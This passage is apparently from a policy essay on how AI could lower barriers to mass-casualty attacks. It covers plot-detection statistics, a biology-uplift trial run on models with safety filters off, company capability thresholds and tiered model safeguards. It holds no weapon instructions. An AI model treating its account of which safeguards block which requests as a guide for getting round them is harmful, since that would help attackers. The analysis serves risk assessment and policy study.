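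The simplest reply to these arguments is that few people want to commit such attacks. RAND, an American research organisation, found that in the 15 years after 9/11, an average of 11 people a year carried out jihadist attacks in the United States or were arrested for plotting them. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) uses a much broader definition that includes violence over personal grievances, but finds only 74 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025. That is about one for every 4.6 million Americans, roughly a fifth of the rate in the table, and most of the people involved were not trying to kill thousands.

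At ISD's rate, ten million capable people would make about two attempts a year instead of ten. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten years would be about 20%. The reply that few people intend such harm is therefore strong while few people are capable of it, but weaker if capability becomes common.

Would-be attackers also need practical skill and materials, and they tend to leave traces while preparing. Researchers can check both claims, at least roughly, against data.

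### How police find lone attackers

*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. About 70% of the plots failed. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found that police and others had wholly or partly foiled 82% of jihadist plots. According to the radio station WFMD, the US intelligence director told Congress that there had been at least three Islamist attacks and at least 15 disrupted plots in 2025.

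| Plots and attacks in the United States | Share that failed or that someone stopped |
|---|---|
| All ideologies, 1990s (Jensen and colleagues) | 52% |
| All ideologies, latest decade to 2021 (Jensen and colleagues) | 75% |
| Jihadist, 1993–2016 (START) | 82% |
| Islamist, 2025 (intelligence director) | about 83% |
| All movements and grievances, 2025 (ISD) | 47% |

None of these rates is near 99%. ISD's figure is probably low because it includes people with no link to any movement, whom informants are unlikely to meet. The rates also depend on which plots become known. Nobody can count the plans that people quietly abandoned, and some plots that police stopped through an informant might have come to nothing anyway.

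Jensen and colleagues found that police most often learn of plots from bystanders, informants and investigations into other crimes. A tip or an informant each cut the likelihood that a plot succeeded by more than 90%, though the plotter's carelessness may explain some of that effect, since careless plotters are presumably more likely to attract tips. Surveillance matters more for jihadist plots. Most of the jihadist plots that START counted as foiled involved government surveillance or an informant who joined early.

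Plotters also give themselves away by making threats or trying to recruit others, and those who did so were much less likely to succeed. So were those who wanted weapons that are hard to get. This is encouraging, because weapons that could kill thousands are among the hardest to get. Plotters who acquired a weapon of any kind were almost ten times as likely to succeed as those who did not.

People who act alone avoid some of these mistakes. CNA (2025), another American research organisation, describes lone attackers as the country's deadliest terrorist threat and says they are harder to catch than members of a group. Jensen and colleagues found that lone offenders were more than twice as likely to turn to crimes meant to cause mass casualties. Such plots rarely involved photographing targets or testing security, so there was less for a guard or passer-by to notice.

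But isolation limits the damage they can do. In *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, McCabe, a terrorism researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the 19 hijackers of 2001, who had planned for years, with the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He had radicalised in isolation and used his car. Because he worked alone, the authorities had fewer chances to discover him, but his attack was also far less destructive than 9/11.

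AI could weaken this trade-off. Someone who gets expert advice from a model needs fewer accomplices, and accomplices are often how police find out.

### Whether punishment deters them

The little direct evidence on how lone attackers respond to the threat of punishment suggests that they respond weakly. According to CSIS, many turn to violence during an acute personal crisis, such as an episode of mental illness, and some want notoriety. Before shooting children at a Minneapolis church in 2025, the attacker scheduled videos to appear online. Attackers who publicize their own crimes are not counting on escaping blame, so the deterrence models fit them poorly.

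Punishment may still deter people around the attacker, such as a supplier who would lose their business for selling to the attacker. Arresting someone for preparing an attack can also prevent it by detaining them before they can carry it out.

CSIS puts more weight on noticing warning signs early. Most attackers confide in someone, post their plans or unsettle people around them, so McCabe recommends clearer ways to report concerns, better threat assessments and easier access to crisis services. These measures don't require police to know who is technically capable of an attack.

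### How far AI has lowered the barrier in biology

Biology provides the best test of whether the need for practical skill still protects the public. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

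Four of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better at one task, growing cells, though this result narrowly missed significance, and it got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

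The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

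Even a modest increase in the number of people capable of a catastrophic crime matters. If AI multiplied that number by 1.4, the ten-year risk in the middle of the earlier table would rise from 10% to 13%. If AI multiplied it by 2.62, the risk would rise to 23%.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a criminal, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks they practised into one project. In these respects, the trial understates how much protection remains. But AI may help complete beginners less than people with some training, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case.

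Models have improved greatly since the trial. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes its 2025 models, including the Claude Opus 4 used in the trial, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

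For a lone offender, CB-1 is the more relevant threshold, since few individuals could run a programme to develop a new weapon. Reports that a model has stayed below "the higher threshold" can therefore reassure readers more than they should. Even when a model crosses CB-1, an ordinary user may not be able to get this help, because Anthropic restricts what the public versions will answer.

In November, Anthropic judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence. Of 32 participants in two test scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often misjudged which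 ideas were new or important.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the verdict but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance, and wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed its mind. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are a company's judgements of its own product, although some are admissions that do not help its sales.

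Attacks on vital services need no laboratory, so the biology trial is a poor guide to them. The AI Security Institute's network test suggests that AI has removed much more of the skill barrier for these attacks than for biological ones.

### Surveillance or control of materials and models

Wittes and Blum argue that protecting liberty and privacy may require strong surveillance and regulation, because private attackers can threaten both as much as a government can. Bostrom's possible remedies include extremely effective preventive policing, restrictions on technology and a narrower range of human motives. The Next Web (2019) called his list "terrifying". Hanson warns against relying too heavily on governance, which would be hard to undo if those in charge abused it or made a serious mistake.

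Mass surveillance also has a practical weakness when offenders are rare. Suppose 20 people in a country of 100 million adults are planning an attack, and software flags all of them along with one in every 1,000 innocent people. Police would then have about 100,000 innocent suspects and 20 real plotters. In 2021 the FBI had just over 3,000 terrorism investigations open, many of which would never lead to an attack, as Jensen and colleagues note. Investigating 100,000 people would swamp the police and needlessly intrude on the lives of nearly all of them.

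Controls on materials affect fewer people, mainly laboratories, suppliers and their customers. They also fit the evidence that plots depending on hard-to-get weapons usually fail. Most attackers choose weapons that are easier to get. Firearms featured in 69% of the incidents in ISD's data, according to WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S.* Restricting one weapon may lead an attacker to another, as the New Orleans car attack suggests, but an attacker who switched from a biological weapon to a car would kill far fewer people.

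Access to AI models can work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strict biology and hacking safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model. Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on honest researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred areas such as virology.

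One case shows how hard it is to decide which requests to block. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that the research could lead to better vaccines, but blocked the request because it could also make the virus more dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies were making such value judgements for all of society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Checking users' requests is also a form of surveillance, even when a company does it rather than the police.

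Despite these drawbacks, controls on materials and models look like the better first choice because they interfere with far fewer people than watching everyone would. Combining controls can also stop more attempts. Two independent controls that each stop 90% of attempts together stop 99%, and three stop 99.9%. The combined figure would be lower in practice because real controls aren't fully independent, and a careful attacker may get past all of them.

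Controls on AI models may lose their effect once an open-weight model of similar ability appears. Suppliers can still help prevent biological attacks, because someone with a downloaded model still needs to obtain materials. Cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids need no scarce materials, so protection would have to come from better-defended networks and working backups.
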